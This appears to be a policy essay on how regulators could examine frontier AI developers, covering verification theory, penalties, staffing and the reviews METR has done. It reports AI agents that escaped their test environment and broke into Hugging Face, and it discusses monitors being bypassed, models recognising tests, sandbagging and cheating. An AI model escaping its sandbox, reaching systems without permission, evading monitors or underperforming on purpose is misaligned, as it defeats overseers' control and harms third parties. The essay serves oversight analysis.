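In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) reports that most of the agents ran on a research model OpenAI had never released, and that OpenAI had turned off some of the usual safeguards for the test. No regulator had examined the model or the test, and no American law required one to.

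In late May, weeks before the Hugging Face breach, an internal OpenAI team saw that an agent was accessing the internet without permission, but OpenAI says it did not understand the implications at the time (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). On 27 June a monitoring tool raised another alert, and the staff on call decided that the test could continue (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*). The agents reached Hugging Face between 10 and 12 July. OpenAI's security staff noticed unusual activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had announced a breach, and connected it to the breach the next day.

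The existing reporting laws were a poor trigger for calling for the full record. California, New York and Illinois share a definition of a critical safety incident, and because nobody was injured, only its clause on models that deceive their developers could have applied. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, think each element of that clause is open to dispute here, and that a material increase in catastrophic risk is the hardest to establish. A Californian official told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

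Arnold and Llerena object that officials often can't tell whether an incident involved deception or greater risk until they have the details that the report is supposed to supply. They would base reporting on whether the information is likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risk. This is a better test, but it still depends on somebody recognising what an event means, which OpenAI's team failed to do in May. A safer rule would be purely factual and require a report whenever a model under test reaches a system it had no permission to reach. Under that rule, the regulator would have received a report roughly six weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face.

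If the regulator had known about the event, its officials might have understood it no better than OpenAI's staff did. But they could have asked some simple questions from Arnold and Llerena's list, such as whether anything similar had happened before and what safeguards OpenAI would add before it restarted testing. OpenAI rebuilt the affected service and resumed its tests in July, and the agents soon began communicating without authorisation again. An official who had asked in June for evidence that the rebuilt service would prevent this might at least have delayed the restart.

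The incident also shows why the regulator should choose which records to read. On 24 July OpenAI promised a full technical report but gave no date, according to Fortune (2026). It published the report on 26 August and was frank in it about the missed signals. OpenAI also let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. But it limited them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, Mission Local reports, and they agreed not to examine whether its safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. The first warnings, in May, fell outside their investigation. California's attorney general has since opened an investigation, and a US senator has sent the company 16 questions. In July, a regulator with on-demand access could have decided for itself which dates to examine.

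### One question for every company

Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days after OpenAI's disclosure, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Mission Local reports that Reuters later linked OpenAI's agents to another incident that the company had not disclosed, involving a German website in May. Nobody outside these companies can say how many more incidents there were, because each company decided what to look for and what to announce.

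This is a good occasion for a horizontal examination. The regulator could ask every frontier developer whether any of its models had accessed a system without permission in the past six months, how long it took anyone to notice, and who decided whether to continue. Officials would then read the logs behind the answers. A company that reported no incidents might have better controls than the others, or it might not be looking for incidents, and the logs would help officials tell which.

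Bank supervisors turned more to horizontal examinations after the 2008 crisis, when critics said that examining each bank alone had led them to neglect risks the banks shared. AI regulators have a further reason to use them, because they lack an agreed measure of safety and can learn a lot from differences in how companies answer the same question. For example, if a rival gave its monitor only five minutes to raise an alert, officials would see that Tarn's allowance of a day was a choice.

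The method is slow to prepare, and it finds only what the question covers. An examination of test environments would not have revealed that one of Tarn's teams was bypassing the monitor during ordinary work. Different companies may also need different questions. A developer that never lets its models run unattended could contribute little to a study of nine-hour sessions.

With a fixed calendar, examiners return every quarter or year, so they can follow one company's whole system and notice gradual decline without waiting for anything to go wrong. But Tarn would know the dates, so it could postpone its longest sessions until the examiners had left, or keep its records in good order only in the weeks before they came. A calendar of topics, like the OCC's 60 examinations a year, also covers only what the planners thought of. For AI, it would make sense to tie part of the calendar to events,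 with an examination whenever a developer starts using a substantially more capable model internally.

### Which claims are worth checking

The economic theory of when to pay for verification begins with Robert Townsend's 1979 paper on "costly state verification". In the paper's model, one party knows the truth and the other can learn it only at a cost.

Suppose a borrower owes a lender 60 and has earned either 100 or 40. The lender cannot see which. If the lender accepted whatever the borrower reported, a borrower who had earned 100 would say 40 and save 20. So the lender accepts a payment of 60 without checking and pays for a check whenever the borrower claims to have only 40. Townsend showed that the best contract has this form if the lender must either always or never check a given report. The payment has to be the same for all unchecked reports, because otherwise the borrower would choose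 whichever of them required the smallest payment.

The lender checks the claim that would save the borrower money. Tarn's equivalent is its claim that T3 can safely work unattended for nine hours. If Tarn instead admitted that its monitor was weak in long sessions and limited those sessions to four hours, it would give up most of what it could gain by lying, and the regulator would have less reason to check.

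This is a problem for triggers such as the thin margin, which send examiners to companies that admit to bad results. Tarn could avoid the examination by leaving those results out. A regulator can reduce this danger by responding lightly when a developer volunteers and fixes a weakness, perhaps by requesting two or three records. It should also examine some filings that report no bad results.

Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png showed in 1989 that checks can be random. In the example, a borrower who earned 100 keeps 40 after admitting it. Suppose the lender can seize everything from a proven liar. A borrower who lies then keeps 60 if nobody checks and nothing if the lender does. If the lender checks a random third of the claims of poverty, a liar can expect to keep two-thirds of 60, or 40, and so gains nothing by lying. The lender saves two-thirds of the cost of checking every claim. Mookherjee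 and Png found that, under fairly general conditions, the best scheme checks at random and rewards people whom a check finds honest. An AI regulator could offer a similar reward by asking for fewer records next quarter from a developer whose logs matched its summary.

The theory assumes that a check reveals the truth, that the penalty hurts, and that the lender will keep checking even though every borrower now tells the truth and the checks never find a lie. All three assumptions are doubtful for an AI regulator.

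### What screening and random examination would find

Suppose ten developers each file four summaries a year, and 5% of those 40 summaries hide a serious problem. The regulator's triggers flag 60% of the summaries with a hidden problem and wrongly flag 10% of the others. These rates are invented, and a real regulator would not know its own for many years.

| | Hidden problem | No hidden problem | Total |
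|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1.2 | 3.8 | 5 |
| Not flagged | 0.8 | 34.2 | 35 |
| Total | 2 | 38 | 40 |

Examiners who followed up all five flagged filings would find a serious problem in about one in four, assuming the examinations missed nothing. That is a good hit rate, but 0.8 serious problems a year would still go unflagged.

Suppose the regulator also examines a random tenth of the other 35 filings, or 3.5 a year. It would find about 0.08 problems a year this way, or one every 12 or 13 years. That is roughly 44 random examinations for each problem found, compared with about four for flagged filings.

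If the aim is to find more problems, loosening the triggers is a better use of examiners' time than picking extra filings at random. A screen that caught 80% of hidden problems and wrongly flagged 25% of the other filings would flag about 11 filings a year. The six extra examinations would find 0.4 more problems a year, or one for every 15 examinations. That rate is much lower than the original screen's but about three times the rate from random picking.

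The regulator wouldn't learn much from random examinations about how well its screen worked, either. Tax authorities can estimate underreporting from random audits because they do thousands of them. After ten years, this regulator would have examined only 35 unflagged filings. Even if all 35 were clean, the true rate of hidden problems among unflagged filings could plausibly be as high as 8%.

The case for random examination therefore rests mainly on deterrence. It raises the chance of examination only from 60% to 64% for a developer that doesn't know whether the screen will catch it, but from zero to 10% per filing for one that has learned what the triggers are and how to avoid them. If the problem lasts all year, there is a 34% chance that at least one of that developer's four filings will be examined. Random selection therefore matters most against the companies that are best at writing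 filings, because the screen is least likely to catch them.

A regulator would find random examinations hard to defend at budget time. If the threat of examination worked perfectly, the regulator would spend money on them every year and find nothing. Stopping them would look like a sensible saving, but the threat would soon disappear. A law that fixed a minimum number of random examinations would protect them from such cuts.

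Deterrence also does nothing about a problem that the developer has failed to recognise. OpenAI's staff don't appear to have kept quiet in May to gain anything. The prospect of an examination might still make a company look harder at its records, as some banks seem to have done before examiners came, but it cannot choose to disclose a problem it has not understood. For these problems, factual triggers and good examiners matter more than penalties.

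### How large the penalty must be

The regulator can work out roughly what it needs to deter deliberate hiding. Suppose Tarn discovers a flaw that would take six weeks to fix, and that the delay would cost it an assumed $100 million. Tarn would save that money by hiding the flaw instead of disclosing it, but it would risk a penalty.

Let *p* be the chance that the regulator examines Tarn, *d* the chance that an examination detects the flaw, *F* the penalty and *G* the gain from hiding. Tarn pays the penalty only if the regulator both examines it and detects the flaw, so its expected penalty is *p* × *d* × *F*. Hiding is not worthwhile if

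*p* × *d* × *F* ≥ *G*.

The New York State Senate's text of the amended RAISE Act sets a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Even if Tarn were certain to be caught, it would pay at most $1 million for a first violation that saved it $100 million. The fines would match that saving only if the attorney general proved 34 separate violations and won the maximum for each.

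The gap is wider with more realistic chances. If the regulator examines half of such filings and detects the flaw in 80% of its examinations, *p* × *d* is 0.4, and the expected fine is $400,000. The penalty would have to be at least $250 million to deter Tarn. If Tarn could avoid every trigger and faced only the 10% chance of random selection on one filing, the minimum penalty would rise to $1.25 billion.

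The EU can impose much larger fines. Article 101 of the AI Act allows up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum is $300 million, and 0.4 × $300 million is $120 million, which is just enough. For a company with $1 billion in revenue, the maximum is about $30 million, which would not be enough even if discovery were certain.

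Large companies may not be much easier to deter, though, because delay probably costs them more too. With the same chances of discovery, the expected fine is at most 1.2% of annual revenue, or about four days' sales. A company would still gain from concealment if it avoided a delay that cost more than that. The expected fine would also be lower unless the Commission imposed the maximum every time, which seems unlikely.

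The calculation leaves out other influences on whether a company is honest. A company caught lying about safety could lose customers and staff and face lawsuits, and these losses might be far larger than any fine. Most engineers would also refuse to hide a serious flaw, even if the calculation favored hiding it. But managers under pressure may persuade themselves that nobody will look. The condition is best read as a test of whether the fine adds anything to the other reasons for honesty, and RAISE's fine adds very little.

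A power to delay the model would work better, because the penalty then grows with the gain. Tarn hid the flaw to avoid a six-week delay. If each week costs about the same, Tarn is weighing six certain weeks against a 40% chance of a longer delay. The regulator can deter it with a total delay of 6 ÷ 0.4, or 15 weeks, including the time for the fix. This calculation doesn't require the $100 million figure, which Tarn knows much better than the regulator does. Ordering Tarn only to carry out the original six-week fix would not be enough unless discovery were certain.

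For a model like T3, delay would require suspending internal use, since there may be no release to postpone. Neither California's law nor New York's gives the regulator that power. Suspension is also a blunt measure, because the public might lose 15 weeks of a useful model over a flaw that took six weeks to fix. Tarn's lawyers would call the other nine weeks punishment without a trial. Officials who were uneasy about this might never use the power, just as the early Comptrollers hesitated to close a town's only bank.

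More frequent examination would allow milder penalties. If the regulator examined every filing that supported a new model's use and still detected 80% of flaws, a total delay of seven and a half weeks would be enough, which is ten days longer than the fix itself takes. A regulator is more likely to impose ten extra days than nine extra weeks, and Tarn is more likely to believe that it will.

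## Examining the full record and keeping it secure

Nobody can read a developer's whole record in the few weeks an examination should last. British nuclear inspectors have the same problem with power stations. According to guidance from their regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), inspectors can rarely assess a whole safety case and rarely need to. Instead, they assess a sample chosen to expose weaknesses in one topic or throughout the case.

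Sampling works because errors tend to repeat. Engineers who got one calculation wrong probably used the same method elsewhere, so an inspector who finds a mistake can widen the sample. If inspectors find no mistakes, they gain some assurance about the pages they did not read, provided the company could not guess which pages they would choose. Nuclear operators also help ONR by arranging independent checks of their important cases before ONR sees them.

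ONR's inspectors concentrate on the parts that matter most to safety. Examiners of Tarn's case who have time for only one sub-claim should likewise choose opportunity, which relies on the monitor. If T3 recognises tests, it could have faked the evidence for the means and motive sub-claims, and the case would then rest entirely on the monitor.

### Three weeks at Tarn

The examiners begin by sending Tarn a scope letter, which states the claim they will test, the dates they will cover, the legal power they are using and the people they want to meet. The dates need to be chosen carefully. When OpenAI invited outside researchers to investigate the Hugging Face breach, it limited them to an 18-day period, which left out the earliest warnings. The letter to Tarn therefore covers every T3 session since the first day of internal use.

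A preservation order goes out the same morning, forbidding Tarn to delete or alter relevant records. It also requires Tarn to switch off automatic deletion, which probably destroys more evidence than dishonest employees do. The order covers staff messages and the exact versions of T3 and the monitor, because testing later versions wouldn't establish how these ones behave. Tarn also sends the regulator a cryptographic hash of each log file, a short string of characters computed from the file's contents. If anyone later changes an entry, the file no longer matches its hash, so the regulator can detect tampering without storing the logs. The hash can't show that the logs were accurate to begin with.

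Tarn's summary came with an index of 24 records, but an index contains only what the company chose to list. The examiners therefore compare it with records that Tarn's job scheduler, the software that assigns computers to tasks, made for another purpose. The scheduler recorded 12,300 T3 sessions in the first four weeks, but the monitor's logs contain only 11,700. The missing 600 all belong to the team that prepares training data, whose sessions have been bypassing the monitor.

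The examiners could have inspected all 11,700 monitored sessions without discovering this, because sessions that bypassed the monitor left nothing in the monitor's logs. If sabotage is equally likely in every session, a monitor that covers 95% of sessions and catches 97% of the sabotage in them catches about 92% overall, which is below Tarn's threshold of 95%. If T3 could tell which sessions were unmonitored, the true figure might be far lower.

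Matching two complete lists takes little effort. Where that is impossible, examiners have to sample, and they need to know how many records to draw. If a fraction *r* of the records has a flaw, a random sample of *n* records will include at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Sixty sessions drawn from the scheduler would have had a 95% chance of including one that bypassed the monitor. For the same chance of catching a flaw in one session in a hundred, the examiners would need about 300. Random sampling is unlikely to find a single bad transcript among Tarn's 1,500 honeypot runs, since a sample of sixty would have only a 4% chance of including it. Software should screen all 1,500, and the examiners should read the transcripts it flags, plus a few dozen that it does not.

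Next, the examiners trace the headline figure, 194 catches out of 200, to the raw trial data. They count the trials, in case Tarn ran 230 and discarded 30, and check how long after each attempt the alert came. The count of 194 is right, but only 148 of the alerts came within five minutes. Some took most of a day, and Tarn counted them because its threshold allows a day.

METR did this kind of tracing when it found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative. Even with a correct count, METR thought the survey was too small and too coarse to support much of a conclusion. It still agreed that the risk was very low, mainly because of evidence that had appeared since. Evidence can be inadequate without the model being dangerous, so examiners should be clear about which they have found.

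The examiners then rerun a test. In Tarn's trials, the monitor caught all 180 attempts in the shorter sessions. A perfect score is suspicious, and Tarn's engineers had both designed the attempts and tuned the monitor. The examiners devise 60 attempts of their own, and Tarn's staff run them on Tarn's computers while the examiners watch, so nobody needs to copy the model. The monitor catches 51, or 85%, with a 95% confidence interval from 74% to 92%. This result and the missing sessions together lower the overall rate to about 81%.

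Examiners should interview staff without a manager or the company's lawyer in the room, though employees may bring their own lawyers. They speak to everyone on the monitoring team, so that the engineer who opposed long sessions doesn't stand out. The data team's leader tells them that monitoring slowed the team's jobs and that somebody switched it off to meet a deadline, a reason no log recorded.

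Finally, the examiners write a report that gives each finding, the evidence for it, Tarn's reply and a date for Tarn's response. Tarn may correct facts in the draft but may not edit the conclusions. The report should also list what nobody examined, or Tarn might present an examination of its monitor as approval of T3.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, caught fire minutes after mid-air refuelling over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. The aircraft had a safety case, which the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave called "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). BAE Systems had compiled most of the safety case, a Ministry of Defence team had accepted it, and the research company QinetiQ had supported it as independent adviser.

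The fire probably started when fuel touched a very hot air duct. Designers had created this danger in stages over about twenty years, by fitting the duct, adding equipment that used it and then adding permanent equipment for in-flight refuelling. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss of XV230. A duct rupture on another Nimrod in 2004 had been a further warning.

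BAE Systems presented its work on the Nimrod safety case as complete in 2004, although it had left more than 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified. Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems deliberately hid the extent of these gaps from its customer. But the customer had put a fairly junior person in charge, and QinetiQ supported the work without reading BAE Systems' reports. Everyone involved tended to assume that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for thirty years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

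The Nimrod safety case had passed each formal stage, yet anyone who counted the unfinished entries in the hazard log could have stopped it in an afternoon. An AI examiner should therefore look at open items first. Examiners should also record which files they opened, because otherwise a reviewer who has barely read the record can claim to have sampled it. Tarn might argue that T3 was "safe anyway" because it had worked for months without an incident. That argument would be weaker than the one about the Nimrod, since nobody would know about sabotage that the monitor missed.

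### Which access answers which question

Deeper access costs more and creates greater security risks, so examiners should request only the access they need to answer their question. METR has tried most of the access options.

A reviewer who sees only documents can judge whether an argument is coherent but can't verify its facts. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report for METR, and they described their review as relatively lightweight.

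Querying a model can prove that it has an ability, but proving that it lacks one is much harder. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5 before release, it ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't set an upper limit on what the model could do without more hard tasks. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, which supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview. METR could also query the model for ten business days with its reasoning visible, and used this access for a small number of extra tests.

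A model's visible reasoning can help explain its score. In 2025 METR had another AI system review GPT-5's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and also revealed many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist then made METR more confident that the results were not misleading, though a checklist is reliable only if the developer answers it honestly.

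Examiners can answer some questions only with access to the weights, or at least the ability to train the model further. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues built models that performed badly unless the prompt contained a password. A little training on good answers often recovered the hidden ability without the password. Examiners could use the same method on Tarn's own machines to check whether T3 had deliberately underperformed.

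| Access | A question it could answer about T3 | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Does Tarn's conclusion follow from its evidence? | The evidence may be wrong or incomplete |
| Logs | Did every session pass through the monitor? | Some events leave no log |
| Interviews | Why did the data team switch the monitor off? | People forget, or fear for their jobs |
| Model queries | Can T3 carry out a hidden side task? | A failure may mean a poor test or a model that held back |
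| Visible reasoning | Did T3 recognise the honeypots? | T3 may not write down everything that affects its behaviour |
| Weights or further training | Is T3 hiding an ability? | Greater risk of theft, and few people have the skill |

Examining Tarn's monitor required logs, interviews and supervised trials, but not the weights. Objecting to sharing weights is therefore not a reason to refuse most examinations.

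### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The closest thing so far to a bank examination of a frontier developer took place at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026, when METR studied how much AI was speeding up the company's own AI research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks, or about 27 person-weeks for one question at one company. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data.

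METR saw measurements from two stages of training, the computing power devoted to each area, benchmark scores for unreleased models, staff numbers and Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI was helping. It also saw forecasts for a future model and held about fifteen interviews. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this was more than METR had expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

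Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. They based the estimate partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 that score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

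Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could argue for a single jump with Mythos and no lasting change in pace. The records of unreleased models make that argument much harder to sustain. An AI regulator that tracked only releases would make the same mistake.

METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but other causes were harder to separate. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Brinsa notes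 that an experiment that is quick to set up may still have to wait for a training run.

METR published this assessment on 5 November alongside its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which compared the findings with what Anthropic had said in August. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

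In the public version of the August report, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was consistent with the company's central estimate but left out how close that estimate was to two.

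The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for faster AI progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the threshold is met when the company observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and can plausibly attribute the change to AI. She concluded that Anthropic had already crossed it. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on expected rather than observed progress.

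A regulator could copy part of this method with very little effort by requesting the private version of a published report and reading the two side by side. Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts as early as 2025, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR acknowledged then that its methods would not have held up against a developer who tried to game the review. In 2026, METR still depended on Anthropic's cooperation. A regulator that could preserve records and compel answers would be harder to deceive.

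### What Anthropic removed

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, though METR could publish its highest-level conclusions freely. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions included the analysis of possible bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz, so readers can't check how METR judged whether the acceleration would continue.

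METR partly made up for the redactions by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but it acknowledged that readers still had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". The redacted evidence might not have settled the question, since METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Cotra, who works at METR, had not seen the unredacted report either.

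Earlier reviews lost much less to redaction. Anthropic could veto or redact the review by Jurkovic and colleagues but removed nothing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR said that, apart from a few stated exceptions, no redacted information had been important to its conclusions. The subject probably explains the difference, because a rival can profit more from knowing how Anthropic speeds up its research than from knowing how it monitors its AI agents.

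In October Anthropic announced a closer arrangement with METR, giving it what Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls employee-like access. Sizov (2026) reports in the Ukrainian outlet InternetUA that six METR researchers would have company laptops, desks and internal tools, and that Anthropic compared them to the examiners regulators station in the largest banks. Under these terms Anthropic can't veto publication and may redact only narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the November assessment, but that work had begun in August, so older terms may have applied.

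The comparison with bank examiners fairly describes where the researchers work, but the OCC does not need a bank's invitation, and a bank cannot edit the OCC's evidence. Voluntary access also lasts only as long as the company offers it. In September, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026).

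### Rules for keeping the record confidential

Bank examiners can see so much partly because the law restricts what they may do with the information. American regulators classify examination reports, ratings and related correspondence as confidential supervisory information, which belongs to the agency even when the bank has a copy. The bank may not publish its own rating. If AI law copied this rule, Tarn could not advertise that officials had examined T3 and found nothing serious.

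The federal Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government documents, has a separate exemption for bank examination reports. An examiner who discloses the names of a bank's borrowers without permission commits a federal crime. Another statute lets a bank give its regulator legally privileged documents without losing the privilege against anyone else. A similar rule would be useful at Tarn, where the frankest account of the missing 600 sessions might be in a memo to a lawyer.

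State AI laws provide only part of this protection. California and New York exempt the quarterly summaries of internal-use risk from public records requests, but those exemptions don't cover an examiner's notes, copied logs and findings. A legislature that created examinations would need to protect these documents explicitly. Otherwise, a rival might be able to obtain the findings through a public records request, and Tarn would have a good argument for refusing to let examiners take anything off its premises.

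### The security case against wide access

Even with strict laws, somebody could steal the files. Tarn's trial results describe which attacks the monitor misses, and this information would help both a thief and a misbehaving model. A regulator holding such files from every developer would be a more attractive target than any one company and would probably have weaker security.

A breach at a regulator can weaken supervision even after the agency has removed the intruders, because companies may share less information with it. In 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a US bank regulator, told Congress that intruders had gained access to staff emails containing sensitive information about banks' finances. JPMorgan Chase and BNY reportedly responded by cutting back the information they sent to the agency electronically.

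Anthropic's redactions are meant to prevent a danger that banking doesn't have. If other developers learned from the redacted material how to speed up their own research, dangerous capabilities could arrive sooner everywhere. An examiner could reveal the crucial idea in conversation, without copying a file.

Having officials read records on the company's premises addresses much of the security concern. Illinois already lets developers require this of private auditors. The extra risk is small if officials use the same locked-down computers as the company's own staff. Several dozen of Tarn's engineers can presumably already read the trial data, so adding three vetted examiners would not make a leak much more likely.

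But reading on the premises also helps the company. Tarn would know which files the examiners had opened and in what order, so it could prepare its answers. Examiners could not easily compare Tarn's logs with a rival's. Tarn would also hold the evidence if the dispute went to court.

A reasonable compromise is for examiners to read everything on site, run their own analyses there on a regulator-owned computer, and copy only what a finding depends on. At Tarn that would mean the list of 600 missing sessions, the results of the 60 new trials and the interview notes. The hashes would protect the rest from later alteration. The regulator would never hold T3's weights or the monitor's instructions, and a thief who broke into its files would learn how often the monitor fails but not how to exploit those failures.

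### Sharing between regulators

Three states will soon receive confidential filings from the same few companies, but none will automatically see the others' filings. If Tarn described its monitor differently to California and New York, both states might miss the discrepancy. Narayan proposes sharing the reports through a platform that financial regulators already use, and argues that New York could do this without new legislation. The idea suits New York because its AI office is part of the state's financial regulator.

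California and Illinois would find it harder to join. Their filings go to emergency management agencies, which would have to gain access to a system built for financial supervision. Each state would also need to confirm that the others' public records laws protected the documents, because a filing that is exempt from disclosure in California might not be exempt when another state holds a copy. One break-in to a shared platform could also expose every state's filings.

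States should share the quarterly summaries first, because they are short and companies already write them expecting outside officials to read them. The logs should stay where they are, but states could also share the indexes of examination records, so that an official in Sacramento would know which logs New York officials had read and could ask about them.

### What the public loses

Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the examiners did their job, and it can protect a regulator that has grown too close to the company. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks, and its depositors knew about none of them. The Federal Reserve published the findings and many of its letters to the bank only after the collapse.

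Britain's Parliament has just run into the same difficulty with METR's assessment. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the unredacted version in November. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused on 4 December. White conceded that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and described this as a trade-off that the company continues to assess. On the same day, Byrne (2026) asked for a confidential copy by 11 December, arguing that reasons for withholding material from the public don't justify withholding it from a committee that would keep it secret.

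Byrne is right about the distinction, though a committee of politicians with a small staff would be an easier target for spies than a specialist regulator. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as necessary for there to be any report at all, but wants the US Congress to subpoena the full version. Legislators would have less need to demand full versions if a regulator had its own right of access. They could ask the regulator whether it had checked the evidence, and a few of them could read the most important parts at its offices.

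Bank regulators keep their ratings secret partly because publishing a poor one might make depositors rush to withdraw their money, causing the failure the regulator feared. That reason does not apply to T3, which cannot suffer a bank run. The main reasons to keep an AI finding secret are that it describes a weakness somebody could still exploit or a method a rival could copy. The first reason often no longer applies once the company fixes the problem.

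An AI regulator could therefore publish more than a bank supervisor does. Once Tarn had repaired its monitor, the regulator could announce that 600 sessions had gone unwatched for four weeks and that Tarn had not known. It could leave out how the new trials worked, say that it had done so, and let a second agency check whether the omission was justified. The regulator should hear from Tarn and then decide what to leave out. If it missed a legal deadline for publication, it should have to explain the delay.

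## Staffing the regulator

In the earlier screening example, ten developers filed 40 summaries a year and the regulator examined about eight and a half of them. According to Hsu's essay for the Systemic Risk Centre, a bank examination can occupy up to a dozen people for six to twelve weeks. If each AI examination took ten people nine weeks, or 90 person-weeks, eight and a half would take 765. An official works perhaps 44 weeks a year after holidays, illness and training, so the regulator would need about 17 full-time examiners for the examinations.

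That figure does not include reading the summaries. If two officials spent a week on each of the 40 summaries, they would use 80 person-weeks, or nearly two more posts. The regulator also needs staff to handle incident reports, check that companies have fixed what examiners found, give legal advice, keep the files secure and manage the office. Six people for all of that is a guess, and probably a low one, and would bring the total to about 25.

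### Why depth matters more than the trigger

The figure of 17 examiners depends on how easily a filing triggers an examination and how deep each examination goes. The table shows the number of full-time examiners for different combinations of these two choices.

| Filings examined each year | Narrow examination (18 person-weeks) | One hard question (27) | Mid-range bank examination (90) | Longest bank examination (144) |
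|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4 (strict triggers) | 2.6 | 3.9 | 13 | 21 |
| 8.5 (original triggers) | 3.5 | 5.2 | 17 | 28 |
| 14 (loose triggers) | 5.7 | 8.6 | 29 | 46 |
| 40 (every filing) | 16 | 25 | 82 | 131 |

The strict triggers catch 40% of the filings with a hidden problem and wrongly flag 5% of the others. The loose ones catch 80% and wrongly flag 25%. The first three rows also include a random tenth of the unflagged filings. A narrow examination, like the one at Tarn, takes three people three weeks on site and another three to prepare and write up. The 27 person-weeks are roughly what METR spent on its single question about the pace of research at Anthropic.

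Switching from the original triggers to the loose ones raises the headcount by about two-thirds, while switching from a narrow examination to a mid-range bank examination multiplies it by five. Where a legislature sets the triggers therefore affects staffing costs less than the type of examination does.

The same 17 examiners could do roughly eight and a half deep examinations a year or 41 narrow ones, enough to cover all 40 filings. In the screening example, two filings a year contain a hidden serious problem. Deep examinations of flagged and randomly chosen filings cover only 1.28 of those two on average, while narrow examinations would cover both. Narrow examinations would therefore find more problems if each were more than 64% as likely as a deep one to detect an existing problem.

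That seems achievable for a question such as whether every session passed through the monitor, because examiners can answer it by matching two lists. It seems much less likely for one such as whether T3 held back on its tests. A mix of deep and narrow examinations is probably best. Two deep and 31 narrow ones would take 738 person-weeks, just within the 748 that 17 people can supply.

Annual averages also understate the staff needed in busy months. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed within a few days of one another that their models had broken out of test environments. Examining all three companies at once with ten-person teams would take 30 people. An office with 17 examiners could send only one team of that size, but it could send five teams of three.

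Dedicated teams need even more people. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people working exclusively on each of the eight largest banks. At that ratio, five AI developers would need 75 to 100 people and ten would need 150 to 200.

### The offices that exist

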